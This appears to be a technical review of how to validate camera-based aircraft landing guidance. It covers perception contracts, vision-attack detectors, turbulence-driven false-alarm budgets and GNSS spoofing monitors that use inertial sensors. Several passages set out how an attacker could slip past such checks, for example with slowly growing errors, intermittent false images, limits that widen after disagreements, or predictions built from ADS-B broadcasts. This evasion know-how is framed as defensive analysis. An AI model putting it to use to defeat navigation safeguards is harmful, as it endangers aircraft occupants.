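The team compared the rules with two real flights, an airline flight from Washington to New York in a CRJ-900 regional jet and a private flight over Ann Arbor in a Cessna 172. Both broke the forward-speed rule, and the jet also broke the height rule at the very end. The team suggests that sensor noise may be responsible, and notes that the limits are rough estimates that pilots don't have to follow exactly. Wind could also matter, because the rules don't account for it. A check that strictly enforced all five rules would have raised an alarm on both flights, though two flights are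 too few to estimate a false rejection rate.

### What the search for counterexamples found

The landing system used a camera on the tail of a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, over the last 800 m of an approach to Ann Arbor. A tool called Breach searched for starting positions and measurement errors that would make the aircraft break a rule. The team first gave the controller the aircraft's true state, with errors added to one quantity at a time, and increased the errors until Breach found a violation. The team then measured the vision system's errors.

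| Quantity | Largest tolerated error | Average vision error |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 15% of the distance | 4.4 m |
| Lateral position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Height | 16% of the height | 0.69 m |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° |
| Yaw | 2.5° | 0.04° |

The vision errors were mostly well inside these bounds, and landings that started on the correct path broke no rules. The margin for height is thin near the ground, since 16% of 5 m is 0.8 m. Measuring height with a corrected barometer reduced the average error to 0.03 m. Breach found no violation, but it tried only five samples for each bound, so this is limited evidence that none exists.

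The team found violations when the aircraft started away from the correct path. With perfect measurements, the system could recover from offsets of about 6 or 7 m sideways and 8 or 9 m vertically. With the camera, the safe range shrank to 4 m on one side and 6 m on the other, and to 7 m below the path and 6 m above it. The aircraft tended to break the lateral-speed rule after large sideways offsets and the descent-rate rule after large vertical ones. In some runs it oscillated so severely that the runway left the image and the vision system failed.

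### How large a vision error is safe?

The tolerances found by Breach apply to the whole approach, but an error that is harmless 2 km out may be dangerous at the threshold. A perception contract sets the allowed error separately for each state of the aircraft. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, the set of estimates that the vision system may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

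- Conformance: the vision system's estimate lies in $M(x)$ for every state and every environment that the contract covers.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates in $M(x)$, the aircraft stays within its safe bounds.

For example, suppose an aircraft must stay within 20 m of the centreline at 2 km and within 5 m at the threshold, and the autopilot always keeps it within 3 m of the camera's estimate of the centreline. The camera's lateral error can then be up to 17 m at 2 km, but only 2 m at the threshold. A full analysis must also account for how earlier errors affect later motion.

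To build a contract, Li and colleagues run the vision system on many simulated images and fit two functions: the average estimate for each true state, and a radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. They want the measured share to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability $1-\delta$, which requires

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, this is about 34,500, and they used 40,000.

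An algorithm then calculates every path the aircraft could follow if its estimates stay within the contract. If all the paths stay within the safe bounds, the algorithm stops. If only some do, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, and fits a new contract. If every path from some group leaves the bounds, it reports a counterexample.

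The team applied this to a simulated landing from 2.3 km, varying the ambient light and the angle of the sun. For starting heights between 118 and 122 m, the algorithm found a set of safe lighting conditions after 12 rounds. The aircraft landed safely in all 30 random simulations under these conditions, but broke the safety bounds in 8 of 10 simulations under the excluded conditions. For starting heights between 100 and 140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulations based on it were unsafe.

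Some of the unsafe conditions were unexpected. The vision system worked poorly in nearly normal ambient light when sun glare hid the runway's features, but it worked well in dimmer light at similar sun angles.

However, the guarantee depends on every estimate satisfying the contract, and only 92.4% of the samples did. At ten images a second, almost one estimate a second would violate the contract. The share rose to 98.6% in the 30 safe landings, but in one of them the aircraft still left the set of paths that the algorithm had calculated, though it stayed within the safe bounds.

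The simulated aircraft also flew at only 10 m/s and could change its heading without first banking. It took about 230 seconds to cover a distance that an airliner covers in 33, so it had far more time to correct each error. The method could apply to an airliner, but the error limits would have to be recalculated.

A contract also can't directly check a camera in flight, because the true state is unknown. Li and colleagues propose working backwards from the camera's estimate to all the true states that could have produced it. The system could then compare these states with the inertial prediction, and if none matched, the camera, the prediction or both would be wrong. Calculating the states is difficult, and the contract covers only conditions like those in its samples, which may not include an attack.

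### Looking for attacks in the vehicle's own motion

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for self-driving cars that monitors how the car responds to its camera instead of the camera's output. The detector is based on the premise that a physical attack on a vision model rarely works in every frame as the car approaches. If the model repeatedly loses and redetects a stop sign, the car brakes unevenly. (Kaur (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, uses the name VisionGuard for a different detector, which examines images.)

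The system combines GPS and IMU data in a Kalman filter to estimate the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical model makes two predictions of these quantities from the car's recent motion, one using a longer history and the other looking further ahead. If both predictions differ from the actual motion by more than set limits, the system issues a warning and starts adding up the differences. If the total passes another limit within a set interval, normally 50 time steps, the system reports an attack. Otherwise it returns to normal, so a single hard stop at a red light need not be reported as an attack.

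VisionGuard detected every attack in the main simulation tests. PercepGuard, which tracks the bounding boxes of objects, detected none of the attacks that hid a stop sign, probably because a hidden object has no box to track. In 30 outdoor runs with a small vehicle travelling at 5 m/s, VisionGuard again detected every attack. It raised false alarms in 3.3% of runs with a genuine sign on the right and in none with a genuine sign on the left. A very bumpy road, heavy rain and dense fog also caused false alarms.

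A heavy aircraft would show much less of this unevenness. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for half a second slows by 1.5 m/s, which is easy to measure. If a flickering camera made an airliner's autopilot alternately command 5 degrees of left and right bank, switching every half second, the aircraft would bank by only about 0.8 degrees each way and move sideways by about 3 mm, assuming the 1.5-second response time used earlier. The gyroscopes would register the rolling, but turbulence causes rolling too. Checking the camera's output directly would reveal the flicker before the aircraft responded.

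Detection could also come too late. VisionGuard took 5.0 to 6.5 seconds on average in two sets of simulated attacks, although these times appear to run from the start of each test, before the attack had much effect. An airliner covers 350 to 460 m in that time, and it takes only about 17 seconds to descend the last 200 feet. Han and colleagues found that the differences had to be added up over a longer interval when the car was slower, with 100 steps needed at 45 km/h and 50 at 90 km/h. An aircraft that responds slowly would probably need a longer interval too.

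The system also trusts GPS, which may be unavailable when an aircraft depends on its camera.

Some physical attacks cause errors that don't flicker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) reports that fixed camouflage on a vehicle can produce errors that form a smooth but false motion as the viewing angle changes. If a landing camera made a similarly smooth error, the autopilot would follow it smoothly, and VisionGuard would have no uneven motion to detect.

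## How tight can the limits be before turbulence causes false rejections?

Turbulence rolls, pitches and lifts an aircraft without any command from the pilot. A check based on smooth flight can reject correct camera outputs during these movements. A check that uses the IMU should not, because its prediction already includes them. But the camera and the IMU never match perfectly, and some of the errors between them grow as the ride gets rougher, so the limits must be wide enough to allow for those errors.

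### The winds an automatic landing has to handle

Automatic landing systems must work in gusty wind, so their approval rules indicate how much disturbance a camera check should tolerate. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the manufacturer simulates landings in varying wind and turbulence, then validates the simulation with real landings, typically about 100. On average, no more than about one landing in a million may touch down less than 60 m beyond the threshold, and no more than about one in a million may touch down with the outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline. The simulated landings at high-altitude airports include headwinds of at least 25 knots and crosswinds of at least 15 knots.

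The US equivalent is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026. Its sample flight manual lists automatic landings in a 25-knot headwind and a 24-knot crosswind. At 70 m/s, that crosswind makes the aircraft point about 10 degrees away from the runway. The guidance classes significant turbulence as a "rare normal" condition, one that seldom occurs but that designers must expect. A check that fails in turbulence therefore fails in conditions the landing system has to handle.

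The FAA offers three wind models for the simulations. The first calculates everything from the average wind at 20 feet, $V_{20}$:

$$V(h)=0.204\,V_{20}\ln\frac{h+0.15}{0.15},\qquad \sigma_w=0.1061\,V_{20},\qquad L_w=h$$

Here $V(h)$ is the average wind at a height of $h$ feet, and $\sigma_w$ is the typical (root-mean-square) speed of the vertical gusts. The scale length, $L_w$, is roughly the distance over which a gust stays similar, and below 1,000 feet it equals the height. In the earlier 2 km example, the aircraft is about 120 m up, so the scale length is also about 120 m. If the wind is 25 knots at 20 feet, it is about 40 knots at the aircraft's height, and the vertical gusts are typically 1.4 m/s.

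### The Dryden gust model

A simulator needs a gust speed for every moment of the flight. The Dryden model produces one by passing random noise through a filter that weakens fast changes more than slow ones, and MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)* implements it from US military specifications. For vertical gusts, the model spreads their energy over different lengths as follows:

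$$\Phi_w(\Omega)=\frac{\sigma_w^2L_w}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1+3(L_w\Omega)^2}{\left(1+(L_w\Omega)^2\right)^2}$$

$\Omega$ is the spatial frequency in radians per unit of distance, so short gusts have a high $\Omega$. The FAA's model uses the related von Kármán formula, which gives short gusts somewhat more energy. Dryden gusts are easier to generate because a simple filter can reproduce their formula exactly.

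The same formula gives the correlation between the gusts an aircraft meets at two moments a time $t$ apart, when it flies at speed $V$:

$$\rho(t)=e^{-Vt/L_w}\left(1-\frac{Vt}{2L_w}\right)$$

In the example, the correlation is 0.92 after a tenth of a second, 0.40 after one second and 0.13 after two. Two successive images therefore show the aircraft in almost the same gust.

The model treats turbulence as a fixed pattern that the aircraft flies through. MathWorks notes that this is valid only if the wind and gusts are slow compared with the aircraft's ground speed. A 40-knot headwind is already 29% of the example aircraft's airspeed. The model also describes average conditions, so a real approach can include bursts much rougher than its typical values.

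### How much the aircraft moves

When an aircraft flies into rising air, its wings produce more lift and it accelerates upwards until it is rising with the air. If its pitch angle stays the same, its extra vertical speed $v$ follows the gust speed $w$ with a delay $T$:

$$\dot v=\frac{w-v}{T},\qquad T=\frac{V\,C_L}{g\,C_{L\alpha}}$$

$C_L$ is the lift coefficient, and $C_{L\alpha}$ is its increase per radian of angle between the wing and the airflow. With plausible approach values of $C_L = 1.5$ and $C_{L\alpha} = 5$, $T$ is about 2.1 seconds. Dryden gusts of 1.4 m/s then typically change the aircraft's vertical speed by 0.8 m/s and its vertical acceleration by 0.5 m/s². These estimates are rough because they ignore the autopilot and any change in pitch.

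Even these moderate movements can cause false rejections if the check's limits are based on normal flying. The usual descent rate on a 3-degree path is 3.7 m/s, and the stable-approach limit is 5.1 m/s. If the descent rate typically varies by 0.8 m/s, it exceeds the limit about 3% of the time, and a check that enforced the limit would reject the camera's output each time.

Rotation has a much larger effect on the image. A sideways gust of 1.4 m/s changes the direction of the airflow by about 1.1 degrees, and the aircraft tends to swing its nose towards the new direction. That swing moves the runway 39 pixels across the example camera's image, or about 3.9 pixels every tenth of a second if the swing takes about a second.

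Suppose a check compares two images a tenth of a second apart and assumes that the aircraft has not turned. Each corner mark has a typical error of half a pixel, so in calm air the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, and a limit of 3.3 pixels would cause very few false rejections. In the gusty wind, the same limit would reject about 40% of correct images because of sideways movement alone. To make false rejections as rare as in calm air, the designer would have to raise the limit to about 18 pixels, which is 18 m at a distance of 2 km. With gyroscopes, the prediction includes the swing, and the limit can stay below 4 pixels. (The swing can even help to expose a camera signal that fails to follow it.)

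### Errors the IMU leaves behind

Timing errors matter more the faster the aircraft rotates. If the aircraft is pitching at 5 degrees a second, a clock error of 10 milliseconds puts the orientation off by 0.05 degrees and the runway's predicted position in the image off by 1.7 pixels.

In the 2 km example, the prediction and the mark have a combined vertical standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, so this error alone is about 2.5 standard deviations. A gate that normally rejects 1% of correct images would reject about 35% of them while the pitching lasts. A filter that accepts delayed measurements, like the one in *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach*, can correct for image-processing time, but only if it has the exact time the camera took the picture.

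Satellite guidance tolerates much longer delays than a camera check, because turning the aircraft hardly changes its satellite position but moves everything in the camera's image. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) assumes a delay of 400 milliseconds in the output of a satellite landing system with a ground station. If the aircraft were turning at 5 degrees a second, the same uncorrected delay in a camera check would shift the predicted runway by 70 pixels.

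Movement during the exposure blurs the image. At 5 degrees a second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears each corner over 1.7 pixels, and a 30-millisecond exposure in dim light smears it over 5 pixels. The middle of the smear corresponds to the middle of the exposure, so timestamping a 10-millisecond exposure at its start adds an error of 0.9 pixels. Thys and colleagues treat motion blur as ordinary measurement noise rather than a fault. If blur counts as noise, the camera's stated uncertainty has to grow with it, or the gate will reject correct images.

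Turbulence also bends the aircraft. According to FAA guidance, gust loads come from turbulence interacting with both the aircraft's rigid-body motion and its elastic motion. If the fuselage flexes between the IMU and the camera, the camera turns slightly and the gyroscopes do not measure it. A bend of 0.05 degrees has the same 1.7-pixel effect as the clock error above. The actual angle depends on the airframe and on where the instruments are, and a camera on the tail fin with an IMU near the nose would be a poor combination. A small set of gyroscopes fixed to the camera mount would measure most of the bending directly.

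The last source of error is sampling. In the Y-12F trial, most images fell between two of the IMU's 100 measurements a second. A computer that uses only the latest measurement can be up to 10 milliseconds out of date, which brings back the 1.7-pixel error. Interpolating between the measurements on either side reduces the error to less than a tenth of a pixel, even when the aircraft is shaking five times a second. Vibration too fast for the IMU's sampling rate is harder to handle because it can appear in the data as a slow movement that never happened. The sensor's range is rarely a problem on an airliner, whose IMU can measure much faster rotation than the aircraft can produce.

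### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Thys and colleagues calculate an acceptable rate of false alarms for a camera that takes over when satellite guidance fails. They start from a target of at most one lost aircraft in 100 million approaches and assume about ten incidents for each accident, which gives a risk budget of 1 in 10 million. They split this equally between continuity risk (guidance disappears) and integrity risk (guidance is dangerously wrong).

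Crews can usually cope with lost guidance, so the team multiplies the continuity share by 2,000. Wrong guidance is harder to notice, so the team multiplies its share by only seven. This allows lost guidance in 1 in 10,000 approaches and wrong guidance in 3.5 in 10 million. Equipment faults take up part of each allowance. The remainder, 8 in 100,000 for lost guidance and 2 in 10 million for wrong guidance, covers causes outside the aircraft, such as radio interference, weather and misleading scenes.

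The aircraft loses guidance only if the satellite signals and the camera both fail. The team allows the satellite signals to fail on 1 approach in 1,000, so the camera can be unusable on 8 in 100 (0.001 × 0.08 = 0.00008). Bad weather accounts for 5 of those 8, which leaves 3 for false alarms.

This allowance is generous compared with that of an instrument landing system (ILS). EASA assumes that a typical ILS has a 2 to 4 in a million chance of losing guidance over 15 seconds. The camera can lose guidance thousands of times more often because it is a backup, but only if satellite failures are rare. At an airport where jamming disrupts one approach in ten, the same camera would leave 8 approaches in 1,000 without guidance, a hundred times the budget. Once the satellites have failed on a flight, the crew faces the full 3% chance of a false alarm.

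### From the allowance to a gate

Suppose the check runs $n$ times during an approach, a single rejection counts as an alarm, and the errors are independent. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 3%, each test can have a false-rejection probability of

$$p=1-(1-0.03)^{1/n}$$

For a measurement of one corner, which has two coordinates, the matching gate in standard deviations is

$$k=\sqrt{-2\ln p}$$

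An approach lasts about 150 seconds, so one test a second gives 150 tests. Each can have a false-rejection probability of 2 in 10,000, and the gate is about 4.1 standard deviations. At 30 tests a second, the gate is about 4.9. Thys and colleagues note that the international definition of continuity risk covers only the last 15 seconds of an approach, which allows slightly tighter gates:

| Tests per second | Gate for 150 seconds | Gate for the last 15 seconds |
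|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 4.65 | 4.12 |
| 30 | 4.88 | 4.38 |

Under these assumptions, running the check 30 times as often requires widening the gate by less than a quarter. The 1% gate used in earlier examples is much too tight. It would cause a false alarm on 78% of approaches at one test a second, and on nearly all at 30 tests a second.

The gate also has to catch dangerous errors. The allowed probability of wrong guidance is 2 × 10⁻⁷, which Thys and colleagues divide between unusually large noise and vision failures. The shares in their article, 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, do not add up to that total, but they would if the second were 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The team assumes that vision failures occur on 1.6 in 10,000 approaches, so with the larger share the gate could miss one failure in 1,000. With the printed share, it could miss only one in 10,000.

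To catch 99.9% of errors of a given size, the gate has to be about 3.1 standard deviations below that size. At ten tests a second, the smallest error the check catches this reliably is therefore about 7.7 standard deviations, or 5.5 m of height in the 2 km example. In EASA's model, the basic type of satellite landing service counts as unavailable if its vertical protection level exceeds 10 m. If the camera has to meet the same limit, the gate is tight enough in calm air.

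If the aircraft is pitching at 5 degrees a second and the clock error has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the vertical uncertainty rises from 0.7 to 1.9 pixels, and the smallest reliably detected error rises to about 15 m. Keeping that error below 10 m would require a clock error of no more than about 6 milliseconds. Coasting without the camera also raises the smallest error the check can reliably detect. In the earlier example with the drone filter's default settings, ten seconds of coasting raised the height uncertainty to 2.6 m, and an error in a single image would then have to reach about 20 m for the check to detect it reliably.

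The assumed failure rate of 1.6 in 10,000 applies to accidental faults. An attacker can choose when to act and how large an error to cause, so neither the failure rate nor the missed-detection rate applies to a deliberate attack.

### Why real errors break this calculation

The gates in the table assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve of known width. If the errors are instead correlated between images, staying the same for five seconds at a time, a 150-second approach contains only about 30 independent tests, and the gate could be as tight as 3.7 standard deviations. But each false rejection then lasts five seconds, during which the aircraft flies 350 m without the camera.

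An error in the stated width matters more. If all the errors are 20% larger than stated, roughly the correction Valentin and colleagues suggested for their network, the 4.1 gate causes false alarms on a third of approaches instead of 3%.

Rare large errors raise the false alarm rate even more. Suppose 99% of images have errors of the stated width, and blur or glare makes the errors in the other 1% three times as wide. The average quality hardly changes, but a gate of 4.1 standard deviations now causes a false alarm on 46% of approaches. Restoring the 3% rate would require a gate of 8.4 standard deviations, which lets through errors twice as large.

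Turbulence also concentrates false rejections in certain flights. Suppose the errors have the stated width on 95% of approaches but are twice as wide on the roughest 5%. On the rough ones, the 4.1 gate rejects 12% of correct images, so nearly every such approach has a false alarm. These approaches alone exceed the 3% allowance. A trial held in good weather wouldn't reveal the problem.

When satellite navigation engineers don't know how often large errors occur, they use a bell curve wide enough to cover them. This makes the check safer, but Bruvik and colleagues point out that overly cautious bounds make the system usable less of the time. Cameras also lack the decades of data available for satellite navigation, and *Integrity of Visual Navigation* observes that there is no commonly agreed framework for checking camera-based navigation. Any limit calculated today for a landing camera is provisional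 until someone has measured the camera's errors on many rough approaches.

### Fixed limits, widening limits and repeated failures

A designer can respond to turbulence by setting one limit wide enough for the roughest air, by widening the limit only when the aircraft's motion is rough, or by waiting for several failures before raising an alarm. The table compares these options for height at 2 km, where one pixel equals one metre. It assumes ten tests a second, the same 3% allowance, independent errors and a typical clock error of 10 milliseconds.

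| Rule | Limit in calm air | Limit while pitching at 5° per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, set for calm air | 3.3 pixels | 3.3 pixels, with about 9% of correct images rejected |
| Fixed, set for rough air | 8.8 pixels | 8.8 pixels |
| Widening with measured rotation | 3.3 pixels | 8.8 pixels |
| Widening, with an alarm after three failures in a row | 1.9 pixels | 5.0 pixels |

A fixed limit set for rough air lets an attacker introduce a height error of up to 8.8 m without detection on every flight, even in calm air. On a 3-degree path, an error of that size moves the touchdown point by about 170 m. A normal glide path meets the runway about 290 m beyond the threshold, and EASA's limit for landing short is 60 m beyond it, so the error would use up nearly three quarters of the 230 m margin. The 3.3 m error allowed in calm air would use up just over a quarter. The limit tightens slowly during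 the approach. If the height prediction stays accurate to 0.5 m, the calm-air limit is still about 2.4 m at 500 m from the threshold.

A widening limit uses the gyroscopes to calculate how much a timing error could matter at that moment. If the clock error is typically $\sigma_t$, the vertical variance becomes

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_0^2+(f\,\omega_x\,\sigma_t)^2$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty in smooth flight and $\omega_x$ is the measured pitch rate. The designer can add similar terms for blur and bending. In the gusty wind described earlier, the rotation is typically about 1 degree a second, so the limit is usually below 4 pixels. It reaches 8.8 only during a sharp movement, then narrows again. Pitching widens the limit only vertically, and yawing only sideways. A timing error also shifts all the corners together, so the filter can add it as a shared error and still check the runway's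 width and shape as strictly as before.

Basing the limit on gyroscope readings makes it more secure, because someone who alters the scene on the ground cannot change those readings and can only wait for a windy day to widen the limit. If the limit instead widened after recent disagreements with the camera, an attacker could introduce small errors to widen it, then larger errors that the wider limit would accept. A limit based on the vision model's uncertainty estimate has a similar weakness, since whatever causes the model's errors could also raise that estimate.

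Widening the limit does not fully prevent loss of guidance. A wider limit lets larger errors go undetected, which raises the protection level. Once the protection level exceeds the maximum safe error, the system has to declare itself unavailable, which Thys and colleagues also count as a loss of continuity. In very rough air, the crew therefore loses the camera either way, through false alarms if the limit is tight or through unavailability if it is wide. Only better timing, shorter exposures and a stiffer mount reduce both kinds of loss.

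If the system waits for several failures before raising an alarm, rejecting one image doesn't end guidance. Skipping a single image barely affects the filter, because the IMU can easily cover a gap of a tenth of a second. If the alarm requires three failures in a row, the gate can tighten to 2.7 standard deviations. It then rejects about 40 correct images per approach but causes a false alarm on only 3% of approaches.

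That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If blur or glare affects three successive images equally, three failures are no more unusual than one, and the same gate would cause about 14 false alarms per approach. In the Dryden model, gusts also last longer than three images. Spacing the tests two seconds apart would be better, because the correlation between gusts has fallen to 0.13 by then. Three failures would then take four seconds to confirm, during which the aircraft flies 280 m. In EASA's model, a basic ILS has 6 seconds to report a faulty glide path, although stricter types have only 2 seconds.

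The rule can also miss intermittent attacks. If two images in every three are false and the third is correct, the count never reaches three. The filter rejects the false images, so they don't move its estimate, but it receives only a third of its normal corrections and the crew gets no warning. Counting failures within a window, such as 10 out of the last 30 images, would catch this pattern. Errors that stay inside the gate are more dangerous, because they pass the test every time. A cumulative test can detect some of them, and it copes fairly well with turbulence because the timing errors change sign as the aircraft rocks back and forth, so they largely cancel over several seconds.

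## Can an aircraft's response to gusts expose a false signal?

Gusts make a check's limits harder to set, but they can also help the check expose a false signal. Each gust moves the aircraft in a way that an attacker can't predict, and the IMU measures the movement at once. A genuine navigation signal contains the same movement, so a false one will disagree with the IMU unless the attacker reproduces the movement. Researchers developed this idea to detect satellite navigation spoofing, so nearly all the evidence comes from that field.

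### Movements that a false signal leaves out

Much of the theory comes from a group at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) summarises the group's earlier studies. (INS means inertial navigation system, and GNSS means global navigation satellite system.) In 2014 the group showed that an attacker can introduce errors so slowly that a filter combining satellite and inertial data absorbs them. An attacker who knew the aircraft's exact path could eventually cause a dangerous error without triggering an alarm.

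However, real aircraft never follow an exact path. The group's next study calculated how an aircraft responds to a standard spectrum of vertical gusts, and used the result to put an upper limit on the risk from the worst possible attack. Testing the strictest landing requirements by simulating gusts instead would have taken about a billion simulated approaches.

The gusty wind in the earlier example typically changes the aircraft's vertical speed by 0.8 m/s. If an attacker transmits a smooth 3-degree path, the height it gives is wrong by about 0.8 m after one second. Satellite receivers can measure changes in position to about a centimetre by following the phase of the signal's carrier wave, so the missing movement stands out.

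The autopilot also moves the aircraft. If a false signal places the aircraft too high, the autopilot makes it descend. The IMU measures this descent, but a false signal that follows a preplanned path doesn't include it. The group found that this reaction made attacks much easier to detect, even without gusts.

Bumps in a road can serve the same purpose for cars. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports that under an open sky, the carrier phase predicted using an IMU matches the measured phase to within millimetres. The prediction includes the small, fast movements caused by an uneven road, so a false signal would have to reproduce those too.

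### A Boeing 747 with a perfect tracker

In their 2017 paper, Tanıl and colleagues assumed an attacker who tracks the aircraft in real time, for example with a laser on the ground, and bases the false signal on the measured position. This is a large advantage, because the false signal then includes the motion caused by gusts and the autopilot's corrections, apart from any tracking error.

The team simulated a Boeing 747 on approach at Mach 0.198, or about 67 m/s. A Kalman filter combined the IMU's data with satellite measurements twice a second. The monitor added up the normalised squares of all the innovations since the start of the test:

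$$q_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nu_i^{\top}S_i^{-1}\nu_i$$

An ordinary gate tests each of these terms separately. The monitor instead raised an alarm if the total passed a limit, which the team set for a false-alarm probability of one in a million. The attack succeeded if the height error $\varepsilon$ exceeded a vertical alert limit of 10 m without an alarm. Since the height error and the total are statistically independent, the integrity risk is a product of two probabilities:

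$$I=P(|\varepsilon|>10\text{ m})\times P(q_k<\text{limit})$$

Instead of trying out a few attacks, the team derived the worst-case fault sequence, which is the series of false measurements that maximises this risk. It has the largest possible ratio of height error to detectability:

$$\rho^2=\frac{E[\varepsilon]^2}{\lambda^2}$$

Here $E[\varepsilon]$ is the average height error and $\lambda^2$ is the average amount that the attack adds to $q_k$. The team expected such a sequence to start with small errors that grow gradually, which corrupts the filter's calibration of its inertial sensors and makes later errors harder to detect. The derivation assumes that the attacker knows the exact error models of the aircraft's navigation system.

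With perfect tracking, a 140-second attack of this kind gave an integrity risk of 5.9 in a million. The average height error was 9.7 m, and $\lambda$ was 26.8, so the attack added about 720 to the total. The limit was about 3,180, which matches roughly ten measurements per update. If so, the total averages 2,800 without an attack and 3,520 with one, so even an attacker with perfect tracking would almost always trigger the alarm.

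The risk rose steeply with the length of the attack. It was below one in 10 million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds, and a few extra seconds raised it about sixtyfold or more. A longer attack needs a smaller false acceleration to build up the same error. Building up a 10 m error in 140 seconds takes a constant false acceleration of about 0.001 m/s², ten times the accelerometer bias in the simulation. Over 280 seconds it takes only a quarter as much, which is much harder to tell apart from an ordinary sensor error. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, so a perfect tracker would have just enough time if the attack began near the start of the approach.

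More frequent satellite measurements also raised the risk, because they gave the attacker more chances to corrupt the filter. The team expects this effect to level off at higher rates.

Because the autopilot follows the false height, an estimate that is 10 m too high puts the aircraft 10 m too low.

### Why a few millimetres matter

No real tracker is perfect, so the team then added random errors to the attacker's measurements of the aircraft's altitude. When these errors had a standard deviation of more than 4 mm, the integrity risk always stayed below one in a billion, the strictest requirement in aviation. Tanıl and colleagues consider 4 mm accuracy unrealistic for any existing combination of laser, radar and camera tracking.

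A 4 mm tracking error is twice the fast noise modeled in the filter, because the simulated receiver's random carrier-phase noise was only 2 mm. Reflected signals added a larger error of 1 cm, but that error changes slowly and largely cancels between successive measurements. The tracking error affects all 280 updates in a 140-second attack.

An attacker could smooth the tracking measurements to reduce their noise, but smoothing also delays them, and the delay produces a new disagreement with the IMU. Tanıl and colleagues expect the delay to matter less for a large aircraft, which moves slowly, than for one that moves quickly.

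### How far the 747 result can be trusted

The simulation used navigation-grade sensors, with a gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees an hour and an accelerometer bias of 10⁻⁵ g. A cheap accelerometer with a bias of 0.03 m/s² could account for a 10 m height error after only 26 seconds, so an attacker would need far less time to hide an error of that size. Tanil also studied how sensor quality affects detection in his 2016 thesis, *Detecting GNSS Spoofing Attacks Using INS Coupling*. He found that the monitors could meet the strictest international requirements for both 747 landings and automatic landings on ships.

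The 4 mm result also assumes white tracking noise, meaning that each error is unrelated to the last. A slowly changing error is harder to distinguish from normal drift.

The risk also depends on when the attack begins. In the main simulations, the monitor started adding up innovations when the attack began. The risk fell when the team delayed the attack. But if the attack begins before the monitor starts, the calculated risk may be too low, because the filter could already contain false data.

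To include tracking errors, the team averaged the risk over only 20 random error sequences. Each sequence gives a calculated probability instead of a success or failure, so the average of 20 can fall below one in a billion. However, a rare sequence with unusually small errors could account for most of the true average, and a sample of 20 would probably miss it.

The monitor is also very sensitive to the filter's uncertainty estimates. With ten measurements per update and every innovation 7% larger than predicted, the total averages about 3,200 without an attack. That is above the limit, so the monitor would raise a false alarm on more than half of all approaches. This would be a serious problem for a landing camera, because a vision model's errors can exceed its estimates by more than 7%.

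### Aircraft that broadcast their own position

An attacker may not need a laser, because airliners broadcast their position and velocity through ADS-B, and anyone can receive the broadcasts with inexpensive equipment. Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan (2022) warn in *Detecting GNSS spoofing of ADS-B equipped aircraft using INS* that an attacker can use these broadcasts to predict where an aircraft will be and produce false signals that can go undetected even if the aircraft has inertial sensors.

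This apparent conflict with the 4 mm result may be partly due to how smoothly the aircraft flies. In Kujur and colleagues' example, the aircraft cruises level at constant speed, so its motion is easy to predict. A prediction from the last broadcast velocity leaves out any acceleration since then. In the gusty approach, a typical vertical acceleration of 0.5 m/s² would make the predicted height wrong by 25 cm after one second, about 60 times the 4 mm threshold.

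Kujur and colleagues propose that aircraft add small deliberate offsets to the positions they broadcast. An attacker who relies on the broadcasts then sends the offset back to the aircraft in the false signal. Their monitor converts each innovation into a position difference in one direction and compares it with a limit. The offset must be large enough to exceed that limit but small enough to keep the broadcast within its required accuracy of 92.6 m. An attacker might try to cancel the offsets, a problem the group left for future work.

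The Illinois researchers have since developed a cumulative version, which adds up the squares of these position differences. In simulated cruise flight, it could detect a tracking error of 10 cm in less than a minute, even if the error changed slowly. An automotive-grade IMU performed almost as well as a navigation-grade one, because the test depends more on short-term noise than on long-term drift. The design also calculates a separate position from inertial data alone, because the original monitor could detect an attack but left the aircraft with a filter the attack had already corrupted.

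### A smartphone on a business jet

A flight test in August 2016 used much cheaper sensors. According to the trade magazine Inside GNSS (2017), researchers placed a smartphone on an armrest in an FAA Global 5000 business jet and compared its accelerometer readings with accelerations calculated from GPS positions. They smoothed both over about five seconds. On the first two approaches, the two sets of vertical accelerations had correlations of 0.93 and 0.96.

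The movements also differed from one approach to the next, so a recording of an earlier approach would poorly predict the movements in the current one. Inside GNSS compares this unpredictable motion to a one-time pad, a random key that two parties share and use only once. Here the key is the aircraft's motion, which appears in both the accelerometer readings and the genuine satellite signal.

The team ran two tests on the difference between the accelerations. One looked for a large average difference and the other for unusual variation. A strict monitor raised an alert only if both tests failed repeatedly within five seconds. A more sensitive monitor also raised an alert if the variation test alone failed often enough. The researchers didn't transmit any false signals. They used the recorded flight data to calculate the accelerations that false signals would have shown on four approaches:

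| Vertical acceleration in the signal | Time on alert, strict monitor | Time on alert, sensitive monitor | First alert, sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0% | 0% on three approaches, 3.7% on one | 45 s on one approach |
| None | 20–36% | 29–49% | 0.5–53 s |
| Genuine, but 0.5 s late | 0% | 14–50% | 3–32 s |
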